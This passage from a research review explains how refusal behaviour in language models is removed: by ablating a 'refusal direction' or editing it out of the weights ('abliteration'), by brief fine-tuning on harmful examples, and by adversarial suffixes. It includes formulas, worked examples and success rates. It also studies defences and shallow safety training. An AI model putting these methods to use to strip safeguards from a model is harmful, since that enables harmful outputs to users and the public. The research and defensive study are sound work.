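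*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) cites a proof that this kind of removal erases all "linearly accessible" information about the concept that r encodes, meaning anything a weighted sum of the activations could pick up. The proof doesn't cover information stored in more complicated ways or guarantee how the model will behave afterwards.

In a real model, subtracting r everywhere will usually leave some of the gap between the means, because r comes from one layer and the difference between the means can point a somewhat different way at the others. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) found that removing the direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the distance between its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts by 37.8%. Over 60% of the distance remained, so the paper's description of the attack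 as collapsing the distinction between the two kinds of prompt seems too strong. The result fits better with the view that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate, and that removal mostly affects refusing.

### Why harmless inputs move too

Removal also changes the activations for harmless requests, which needed no correction. In the example, the harmless mean moved from (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96) because removal set its component along r to zero, while the usual value for a harmless request was 1.2. The model may never have produced activations like this before.

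Marshall and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in the method. Most earlier work assumed that a zero component means the absence of the concept. They point out that activations are often far from zero, and that the typical level of most behaviours in a network isn't "none". Turning a thermostat to zero doesn't return a room to its normal temperature, for much the same reason. Their correction removes the component along r and then puts back the amount that harmless requests normally have:

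h′ = h − (r·h)r + (r·μ_harmless)r

In the example, this adds 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) to the result of the plain removal. Both means then equal (2, 0), so the harmless mean is back at its original value, and harmful requests have the same component along r as the average harmless request.

They tested the corrected method on ten models. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 most clearly needed the correction. It is a recurrent network, which processes text through a compressed running memory instead of a transformer's attention. After plain removal, it produced strings of stray characters, but with the correction it wrote readable text and still didn't refuse. The researchers inspected the activations and found that plain removal was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. How much the shift matters seems to vary between models, and the transformers that Arditi's team used evidently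 worked despite it.

The correction didn't give complete control over refusal either. Harmful requests still drew somewhat more refusals than harmless ones at the same setting. A more sophisticated erasure technique didn't help and often made the results worse. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their direction may have been imperfect or that plain removal may not fully erase refusal, and leave open whether any linear method could.

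### What happened in the 13 models

The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had trained some to refuse by ordinary fine-tuning and others by preference optimisation, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include disinformation, fraud and malware. They scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged safe. Using both helps catch gibberish, which contains no apology but isn't harmful.

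Without intervention, the models refused nearly every request. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rates and produced unsafe answers across the five families. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. So 99 of the 100 answers contained no refusal phrase, and the classifier judged 85 unsafe. About 14 answers contained no refusal phrase but were still classified as safe. They might be evasive or confused, harmless replies to borderline requests, or classifier mistakes.

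A second test, on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public set, had more complicated results. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, according to HarmBench's own judge. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the software places before the user's message.

| Model | Unaltered, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
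|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With their default system prompt, the altered Llama 2 models still did not comply with most harmful requests. That prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is much shorter and contains no such instruction. The researchers suspect that removing the direction disables a trained reaction but leaves the model able to follow instructions, including an instruction to behave safely. If so, a business that runs an altered model could restore some caution through the system prompt, but a person who wants harmful answers can leave that prompt out.

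The success rates without a system prompt are therefore the better guide to what the edit does to an open-weight model. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the requests still didn't produce an answer that the judge counted as harmful, and the success rate alone doesn't show how many of those requests the model refused.

For the reverse test, Arditi and colleagues added the direction while giving the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The models refused these instructions, which they normally answer. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous and people shouldn't attempt it without proper guidance. In the preview, the same model declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be unethical. There was no reason to refuse either request, so the model made up reasons for a refusal that the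 researchers had caused.

Adding a direction to cause refusals had some precedent, and the preview describes its own result as unsurprising. In 2023, Zou and colleagues added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues also found a refusal direction that year. Steering with it changed the model's multiple-choice answers but didn't stop it from refusing when it wrote freely. Arditi's team contributed a method of removing refusals that worked on free text in many models.

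### Why the two tests together support a causal claim

Anyone can compute a difference in means between two sets of text, such as long and short requests, or requests in French and English. The difference between harmful and harmless requests along r shows only a correlation. r could be like a dashboard warning light that comes on when the engine overheats but has no effect on the engine.

Removing r from the activations tests whether it helps cause refusals or only accompanies them. Without r, the model mostly stops refusing, so some later step in the computation must depend on it.

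However, removing the direction might stop refusals only because it damages the model in a general way, and refusal might be one of the first behaviours to go. Adding the direction tests this explanation well, because a damaged model would be unlikely to start writing fluent refusals to questions about yoga. Addition wouldn't be enough by itself either, because adding the direction strongly could trigger refusal through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Removal shows that ordinary refusals do depend on this direction. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and call it a mediator, meaning an intermediate step through which the harmful request has its effect.

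The way they selected r could still raise a doubt. In the paper, they picked it from many candidates because it did well at both removing and inducing refusal. With enough candidates, one might do well at both by luck, though the separate test requests make this unlikely. The preview gives cleaner evidence because they chose its direction only by how well removing it stopped refusals. That direction also induced refusals, as the hypothesis had predicted, even though they hadn't selected for this.

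It could also be that deleting any direction has this effect. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts sound as well as text. It measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing before it has written anything, by comparing the logits z of first tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those that usually open a helpful answer, such as "Sure":

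G = log Σ_refusing exp(z) − log Σ_complying exp(z)

Removing the refusal direction made the model comply with requests it had refused, and produced 60 of the compliant answers in the study's sample. Removing random directions changed G by at most 0.02 at every place tested, which would alter the odds of a refusing opening over a complying one by about 2%. Random directions are a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they will hardly overlap with anything the model uses. But the result does rule out the idea that any small deletion disrupts refusals.

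Arditi and colleagues tested whether removing the direction just stops the model from producing certain phrases. An altered model could still write typical refusal phrases when asked, but it no longer tended to produce them in response to harmful requests.

They also found signs of the same mechanism in an attack that doesn't change the weights. In this attack, the attacker appends a string of text, called an adversarial suffix, to a request to make the model answer it. In a preliminary analysis, these suffixes kept the refusal direction from spreading across token positions. If an attack through the prompt and an edit to the activations both work by suppressing the same signal, that signal is more likely to matter in ordinary use.

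The direction seems to predate safety training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that it is already present in base models, which have been pretrained but not chat-trained. Together with *SafeEvo*'s finding that such models already refuse some harmful queries, this suggests that safety training mostly connects an existing signal to refusing, which would help explain why the connection is so easy to break. The signal also isn't tied to English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) used the same method on requests in other languages, with a separate list of refusing first words for each, and concluded that the direction is shared across safety-aligned languages.

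The preview acknowledges that its writers don't fully understand how a model computes the direction from a harmful text, or how the direction turns into the words of a refusal. They also weren't certain that the result would hold for larger models or other kinds of training. The tests don't show that r is the only direction involved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions with a large shared component, and that removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds together suppresses refusals broadly.

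### The same removal as an edit to the weights

Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as repeating directional ablation on every run.

Each block's output is a matrix of weights W multiplied by some internal vector x. Removing the direction from that output gives

Wx − r(rᵀWx) = (I − rrᵀ)Wx

Here rᵀ is r written as a row, so rᵀWx is the dot product of r with the output. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and rrᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector that lies along r. Matrix multiplication gives the same answer however the terms are grouped, so one can multiply (I − rrᵀ) by W first and by x afterwards. The first product doesn't depend on the input. Someone can compute it once and save it in place of the old weights:

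W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

With r = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, I − rrᵀ is the matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Suppose W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and x is (2, 1). The unedited block writes Wx = (3, 2), and removing the part along r leaves (0.96, −0.72). The edited matrix W′ has rows (0.64, −0.32) and (−0.48, 0.24), and multiplying it by x gives the same (0.96, −0.72) directly.

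For the edited model to behave exactly as it would under directional ablation, the edit has to cover everything that writes to the residual stream, including the matrix that supplies the first vector for each token and the output matrices of the attention blocks and MLPs. The stream then starts with no component along r. The first block reads the same vector as it would under directional ablation, computes the same x and adds an output with no component along r. The sum also has no component along r, so the same reasoning applies to each later block. The two versions therefore have the same activations throughout and the same logits, which means the results for removal at run time apply to the edited model without a separate experiment.

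The edit is small in the sense that it subtracts a rank-one matrix, rrᵀW, so every column of W changes by a multiple of the same vector r. But it can alter nearly every number in the matrices it modifies. The edit is also fixed, so it affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and how much ability the model loses has to be measured.

The researchers who published the method argued that it created no new risk. Others had already shown that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples could cheaply undo safety training, and a version without safety training was already public for every model in the study. Removing refusals was indeed already possible, but their edit made it easier, and judging from 10a Labs' counts, convenience also seems to matter a good deal.

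The paper calls the edit weight orthogonalization because it makes every column of the matrix orthogonal, or perpendicular, to r. The more popular name is "abliteration". *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) credits a developer known as FailSpy with coining it in 2024 from "ablation" and "obliteration". In machine learning, ablation, a term borrowed from brain surgery, means removing part of a system to find out what it contributes. People who use the newer word are usually more interested in the altered model than in what the removal reveals, and many also apply it to related edits, including some that remove several directions at once.

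## Whether refusal is a single direction, and whether newer models resist its removal

Arditi's team removed one direction, and many later edits remove several. Researchers disagree about how many directions refusal occupies and whether using more of them makes a model harder to alter. The answer matters to those who hope to make removal difficult, because refusals spread over many directions might survive the loss of one.

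### Cones of refusal directions

Difference in means gives a single direction for any two groups of activations, so it can't show whether other directions would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted a random vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests while hardly changing its answers to harmless ones.

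They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ to b_N, and combine them in any proportions without negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λ ≥ 0 and at least one is above zero

The vectors r form a cone, which is a quarter of a plane with two starting vectors and an eighth of three-dimensional space with three. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions rose, removing a sampled direction more often left refusals in place, and this began at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models.

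So there is no unique refusal direction, but the directions in a cone might all act on one mechanism. Being perpendicular doesn't make them independent. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, removing v from an activation h leaves its component along r alone:

r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h

But later layers compute with the altered activation, and this may change how much they write along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

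They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions are "representationally independent" if removing one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. Several refusal directions passed this test, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. The researchers also wrote adversarial suffixes, added to the prompt, that were designed partly to suppress one of these directions. The suffixes made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did.

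In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also removed several independent directions together. The success rate rose with each added direction up to four, when it exceeded the rate from removing a single difference-in-means direction. Further directions added little. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement. This suggests that the independent directions have somewhat different effects, but the evidence comes from one small model, in which four of them were needed to beat a single ordinary direction. The researchers also acknowledge that using the same target answers in every search may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

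### Why several directions may need only one removal

The number of directions an attacker has to remove depends on how the model combines them. Suppose a model adds the components of an activation along two perpendicular directions and refuses if the total is high enough. The activation for a harmful request has a component of 3 along each direction, and the activation for a harmless request has a component of 1.

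| The model refuses if the total is above | Harmful request, unaltered | One direction removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6, refuses | 3, answers | 0, answers |
| 2.5 | 6, refuses | 3, refuses | 0, answers |

With the higher threshold, removing either direction stops the refusal. Adding 4 along either one to the harmless request brings its total to 6 and causes a refusal. Both directions therefore pass the tests of removal and addition, but an attacker needs to remove only one. With the lower threshold, the remaining direction still causes a refusal, so the attacker has to remove both.

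Removing any one direction in a cone stops many refusals, so these directions resemble the first case. A model with a five-dimensional cone may be no harder to alter than a model with one refusal direction, and might even be easier, since there are more directions an attacker could find. The example also shows that a cone doesn't require several mechanisms, because the imaginary model checks a single number, the total, which depends only on the component along the direction midway between the two.

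Real models may also have backups, and the result in Gemma 2 2B is some evidence for them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features that take part in refusal only after earlier features are suppressed. If a model has such backups, removing one direction will leave some refusals in place, but only an experiment on that model can show how many.

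### Removing several related directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for removing several directions together in *SOM Directions are Better than One*. They cite evidence that models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, across several closely related directions. If refusal is like this, a single average over all harmful requests will hide the differences between its directions.

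Their method uses a self-organising map, a grid of points that training pulls towards the data. Each point settles in a different region of the activations for harmful requests, and neighbours on the grid stay close together. Subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from each point gives a set of directions. The researchers prove that a map with only one point ends up close to the mean of the harmful activations, so the earlier difference-in-means method is very nearly a special case of theirs.

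Piras and colleagues tested removing several directions on eight models, one of which had an extra defence against attacks. This suppressed refusals better than removing one direction or using prompt-based attacks. Unlike the perpendicular vectors that define a cone, these directions are closely related, so removing several may partly make up for an imprecise estimate of a single direction.

The researchers also left each model's default system prompt in place. Arditi's team had found that Llama 2's default prompt makes an altered model much more cautious. Some of the benefit of removing more directions from Llama 2 could therefore come from making the model less responsive to its system prompt.

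### Different kinds of refusal have a common core

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* explains how refusal could have many directions and still be easy to control with one. The researchers computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing information and abilities the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

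Adding any of them nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. As the researchers added more of a direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased together. The style of refusal depended on the direction. The one computed from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it wasn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

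At the strengths used in the main results, most of the directions made the models refuse over 90% of both harmful and harmless requests, so there was little room for the directions to differ. The researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths, which makes the similarity between directions more convincing.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A small core of features appeared in all eleven kinds of refusal, and many other features were specific to a topic or style. The directions seem to be different mixtures of the same core, which would explain why adding any of them makes the model refuse.

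Removing a direction had less uniform effects than adding one. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful requests that the models stopped refusing after the researchers removed one direction.

| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from all eleven kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9 to 73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 to 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 to 14.1 | 81.1 |

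The mixed direction is still a single direction, and removing it worked far better than removing most of the others. So a narrow direction can fail because it misses much of what the different kinds of refusal share, even in a model where removing the right single direction would be enough.

The exact percentages are less certain. Removing the general safety direction stopped only 14.1% of refusals in Llama 3 8B, whereas Arditi's team stopped almost all refusals in the same model by removing a single direction. The two studies used different requests and judges, and the later one computed each direction from fewer examples, so the result evidently depends a good deal on these choices.

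### Recognising harm and refusing

Some of the directions that researchers associate with refusal may detect harm rather than produce the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites two further studies with similar results. Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction that detects harm from one that carries out the refusal, and Yeo and colleagues (2025) found different sets of features for the two. If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, an attacker can leave the first intact, so counting every direction associated with refusal would overstate how many the attacker needs to remove.

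Models almost never refuse multiple-choice questions, even on hazardous subjects, which gives another way to separate refusal from the danger of the subject. Epifantsev and colleagues compared open and multiple-choice forms of the same questions along the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with that direction of 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless questions. Both forms cover the same subject, so this direction can't simply represent how dangerous the subject is.

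The instruction to answer with a letter mattered more than the list of options. Removing the refusal direction from the multiple-choice activations hardly changed the probabilities of the letters, which suggests that the model needs little from that direction to choose an answer. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, which refused few of the questions. Epifantsev and colleagues also computed their direction by comparing refused prompts with answered ones, so it was bound to have some connection with refusing.

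### Comparing older and newer models

Removing a single direction was enough to stop most refusals in models from 2023 and 2024, but it might not work as well on newer ones. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool that the Financial Times tested, claims that removing directions tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. He made the claim when introducing his own alternative.

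Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, with each pair from one family. In the four larger pairs, the newer model appeared 9 to 23 months after the older one. Young applied three direction-based edits and Weidmann's optimisation-based edit to every model, and a fourth direction-based edit to the smallest pair. Weidmann's edit adjusts the weights without estimating a refusal direction. It makes the model's internal outputs for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones, while keeping the outputs for harmless requests nearly the same.

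After each edit, an automatic judge called WildGuard counted how many of 972 harmful requests the model still refused. Young chose the edits using other requests, but 44 of the 972 matched or nearly matched a request in the dataset those came from. The table gives the change in refusal rate from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

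| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits, on average | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

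The results show no general trend. Between the older and newer model in each pair, refusal changed by about −1 to +37 points after direction-based edits, and by −26 to +34 points after the optimisation-based edit. In each Qwen pair, the newer model already refused more than the older one before any edits, by about as much as it did after the direction-based edits.

Testing a model with only one kind of edit can make it look highly resistant to refusal removal when it isn't. Gemma 4 31B refused 89.3% of the requests before a plain difference-in-means edit and 90.1% after it. After the optimisation-based edit, the same model refused 0.6%.

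The results also depended on the choice of requests. About a fifth of them asked for malicious code and came from a collection Young compiled. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on these requests, but 6.8 points lower on those from public test sets. The newer OLMo model refused more of both kinds than the older one.

Young also tested a version of the self-organising-map method, which removes several directions. It left fewer refusals than plain difference in means in all ten models, but more than a refined single-direction edit in seven of them. The refined edit removes from the refusal direction whatever it has in common with harmless requests, and keeps the weights closer to their original scale. Removing one direction carefully may therefore matter more than removing several. However, Young's version of the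 map method differs from the one Piras and colleagues used, and may understate how well theirs works.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Each edit depends partly on chance, because the software that produces it starts from random choices. Young repeated all ten edits in the smallest pair with different random choices, and the share of requests refused changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The optimisation-based edit's increase of 14.2 points fell to zero in the second run.

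From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of one edit has a standard deviation σ of about 9.2 points from run to run. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of

σ√2 ≈ 13 points

A change between an older and a newer model must therefore reach about 26 points, or two standard deviations, to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Averaging three edits reduces the standard deviation of the change to σ√(2/3), or about 7.5 points, so the direction-based averages are more reliable than the result of any single edit.

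Young then assumed either that this variation is the same for every model or that it is greatest for models that refuse about half the requests. Only the increase after direction-based edits in the OLMo pair stood out under both assumptions. Even that result depends on the estimate of σ, which comes from models of 4 and 7 billion parameters and may not hold for models several times larger. If the variation is at the top of the plausible range, the increase no longer stands out under the second assumption.

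The optimisation-based results are weaker because Young ran that edit only once on each of the larger models. The largest increase with this edit was in the Qwen pair, where the altered Qwen3.8-27B still refused 40.4% of the requests. A public version of the same model, altered by the same method, refused 26.4%. Using that version instead would reduce the increase from 34 points to about 20.

Every edit also had a fixed search budget and a limit on how far it could change the model's behaviour on harmless requests, so the results show only what an attacker can achieve within those limits. Young also tested eight altered models that others had published, and four refused less often than Young's best version of the same model. One altered copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. For Olmo 3.1, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. Those four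 models behaved less like the originals than Young's versions did, but their average scores on tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals'.

No person checked the judge's decisions, and nobody has validated WildGuard on the outputs of altered models. This is a particular concern for the OLMo pair, because the same developer made WildGuard and both OLMo models, and trained the models partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. Direction-based edits still produced an increase of 32.3 points under a second judge from another developer, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the result. Young also switched off the models' written reasoning, so newer models might refuse more often when they can reason before answering.

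Part of the difference between models could come from their design. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can reintroduce a direction that the edit had completely removed. In the earlier worked example, the edited matrix produced (0.96, −0.72), which has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8). If the model then doubled the second number, the result would be (0.96, −1.44), whose component along r is about −0.58.

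Young corrected the refined single-direction edit for this rescaling. All four models then refused less, and refusals fell most in the newer ones. But Olmo 3.1 still refused 57 points more than OLMo 2, down from 61 before the correction, so rescaling explains little of the difference.

Refusals in Olmo 3.1 may be spread over more directions. Young cites an experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model in which more varied refusal openings spread refusals this way and made removing a single direction less effective. Alternatively, later layers might compensate for what the edit removes. Young did not measure either effect. Whatever the cause, Olmo 3.1 resisted only direction-based edits. After the optimisation-based edit, it refused slightly fewer requests than its predecessor.

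## Removing refusals by gradient training

Developers teach models to refuse by supplying examples of the behaviour they want and using an algorithm to calculate how to change each weight. The same method can teach a model to stop refusing. Removing a refusal direction works only if the edit affects the parts of the model that refusal depends on, but training doesn't require anyone to know where those parts are.

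### What a gradient is

Training starts from a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's answer:

loss = −log p(answer | request)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to write that answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. The gradient is a list with one number for every weight, which shows how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

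new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Each update is a gradient step that makes the training example's response to a harmful request more likely. The calculation is the same whether that response is a refusal or a compliant answer.

Suppose a model can begin its reply with only two words, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the logit of the refusing word is higher by d, the softmax function gives

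chance of complying = 1 / (1 + eᵈ)

When the logit for refusing is 4 higher than the logit for complying, the chance of complying is 1.8%. If training shifts the difference by 8, so that the logit for complying is 4 higher, the chance rises to 98.2%.

| Refusing leads by (logits) | Chance of complying | Loss on a compliant example | Gradient with respect to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0.98 |
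| 2 | 11.9% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 88.1% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| −4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The gradient is largest when the model is most certain to refuse, so training on compliant answers changes the model most at the start and very little once it complies. The example also shows that a fairly modest difference between two logits can make a model refuse 98% of the time.

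An attacker can use gradients to train a model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. A business can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data. An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and use gradients to search for text that makes the model comply.

### Deliberate training on harmful examples

Several groups showed in 2023 how little training an attacker needs. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, an API-only model, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5. Training raised the share of replies with the worst score from 1.8% to 91.8%. Ten examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to make the model respond to nearly any harmful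 instruction.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained similar results with open weights. They removed the refusals of eight models from five organisations, including Llama 2 and Falcon, with 100 examples and an hour on one graphics processor. The examples were single exchanges in English, but the altered models also complied in longer conversations and in other languages, such as French and Chinese, and they still answered ordinary questions well. Yang and colleagues estimated that the safety training they had undone used about 100,000 examples.

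Both studies used models that are now old and mostly small, but their results still help show what the training changes. The altered models complied with kinds of request that the examples didn't cover. Yang and colleagues tested for this by leaving three categories out of the training data. If the examples had worked by supplying harmful information, they should have had little effect on those categories. The models seem instead to have learned to answer user requests in general. This fits with Zhao and colleagues' finding that similar training removes refusals but barely changes the internal signal that a request is harmful.

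### Why a few steps are enough

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that refusals are easy to train away because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder | harmful opening)

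Suppose that a pretrained model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 40% chance of continuing once it has started, so the chance that it does both is 20%. Safety training could reduce the chance of starting to 0.1% without changing the chance of continuing, which would lower the combined chance to 0.04%. The model would look 500 times safer, but if anything got it past the opening, it would still have a 40% chance of continuing.

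To see whether real models are like this, the researchers took harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each point in an answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model with those of the pretrained model it came from. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D = Σ p_chat × log(p_chat / p_pretrained)

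The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

The opening of a reply also strongly influences what follows. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. In ordinary text, a refusal opening is usually followed by more refusal, so a model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training then only has to make such openings more common. When the researchers instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

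Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training ends up shallow. First, people who write example refusals don't naturally write ones that begin by helping and then stop. Second, in reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it writes itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for continuing.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses the change in the first few tokens of the answer, where it is concentrated. At the start of fine-tuning, the loss and the gradient were both much larger for these tokens than for later ones, as expected from the two-word example. The success rate of attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

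This could still be a coincidence, since fine-tuning changes every token position to some extent. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and left later tokens nearly free to change. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 88.9% for Llama 2 and 81.6% for Gemma without the penalty, and 4.6% and 1.9% with it. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the penalty out, but the experiment is good evidence that the early tokens matter most.

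Shallow safety training helps explain why six steps can be enough to remove refusals, but a model with deeper safety training can lose them too. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Supplying five harmful tokens then worked only 2.8% of the time, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

The word "shallow" also describes the model's output better than its internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted a model partway through a reply and inserted the chat markers that normally come at the start of one. The activations at those markers separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly when the markers were inserted later in the reply. The model evidently keeps computing information about harm after the opening of its reply, even though safety training does little to make it act on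 that information there.

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately, and newer safety training can shift its main effect beyond the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding how to respond. The trained model then differs from the untrained version throughout the assessment, with the largest difference near the decision. Tampering with the opening words should therefore be less useful, but anyone with the weights could still train the model to reach a different decision.

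### Losing safeguards by accident

People usually fine-tune a model to make it better at a job and have no interest in its refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the everyday instructions in Alpaca. Afterwards, 31.8% of its replies to harmful instructions got the worst score for harmfulness.

The size of this effect varies widely. The table shows Qi and colleagues' 2024 figures for the percentage of harmful requests that two models fulfilled after training on different harmless datasets.

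| Training data | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| School mathematics problems | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Gemma hardly changed, while Llama 2 became noticeably less cautious on two of the three tasks. A business therefore can't assume that a model is still safe just because its training data were harmless, or because another model stayed safe after the same training.

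Training on harmless examples may weaken refusals because models tend to forget earlier training when they learn something new. Another possible cause is that being helpful can conflict with refusing, and the new examples reward only helpfulness. The opening tokens probably matter too, because harmless examples all begin with an answer, which makes refusal openings a little less likely in general. With the researchers' penalty on the first five tokens, Llama 2 fulfilled 3.2% of harmful requests after learning to write summaries, compared with 23.4% without it. The penalty lowered the summary score slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1, and reduced accuracy in mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%.

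Adding examples of refusals to the training data is a simpler precaution, but it only partly works. With 500 such examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. The damage was consistently worse for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a company that tests its customised model on only a few subjects might miss the problem.

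### Searching over inputs instead of changing the weights

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) used gradients to find adversarial suffixes. The search changes only the text after the request. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust them gradually as training adjusts weights. Instead, it replaces some tokens with others and uses the gradient to help choose which replacements to try.

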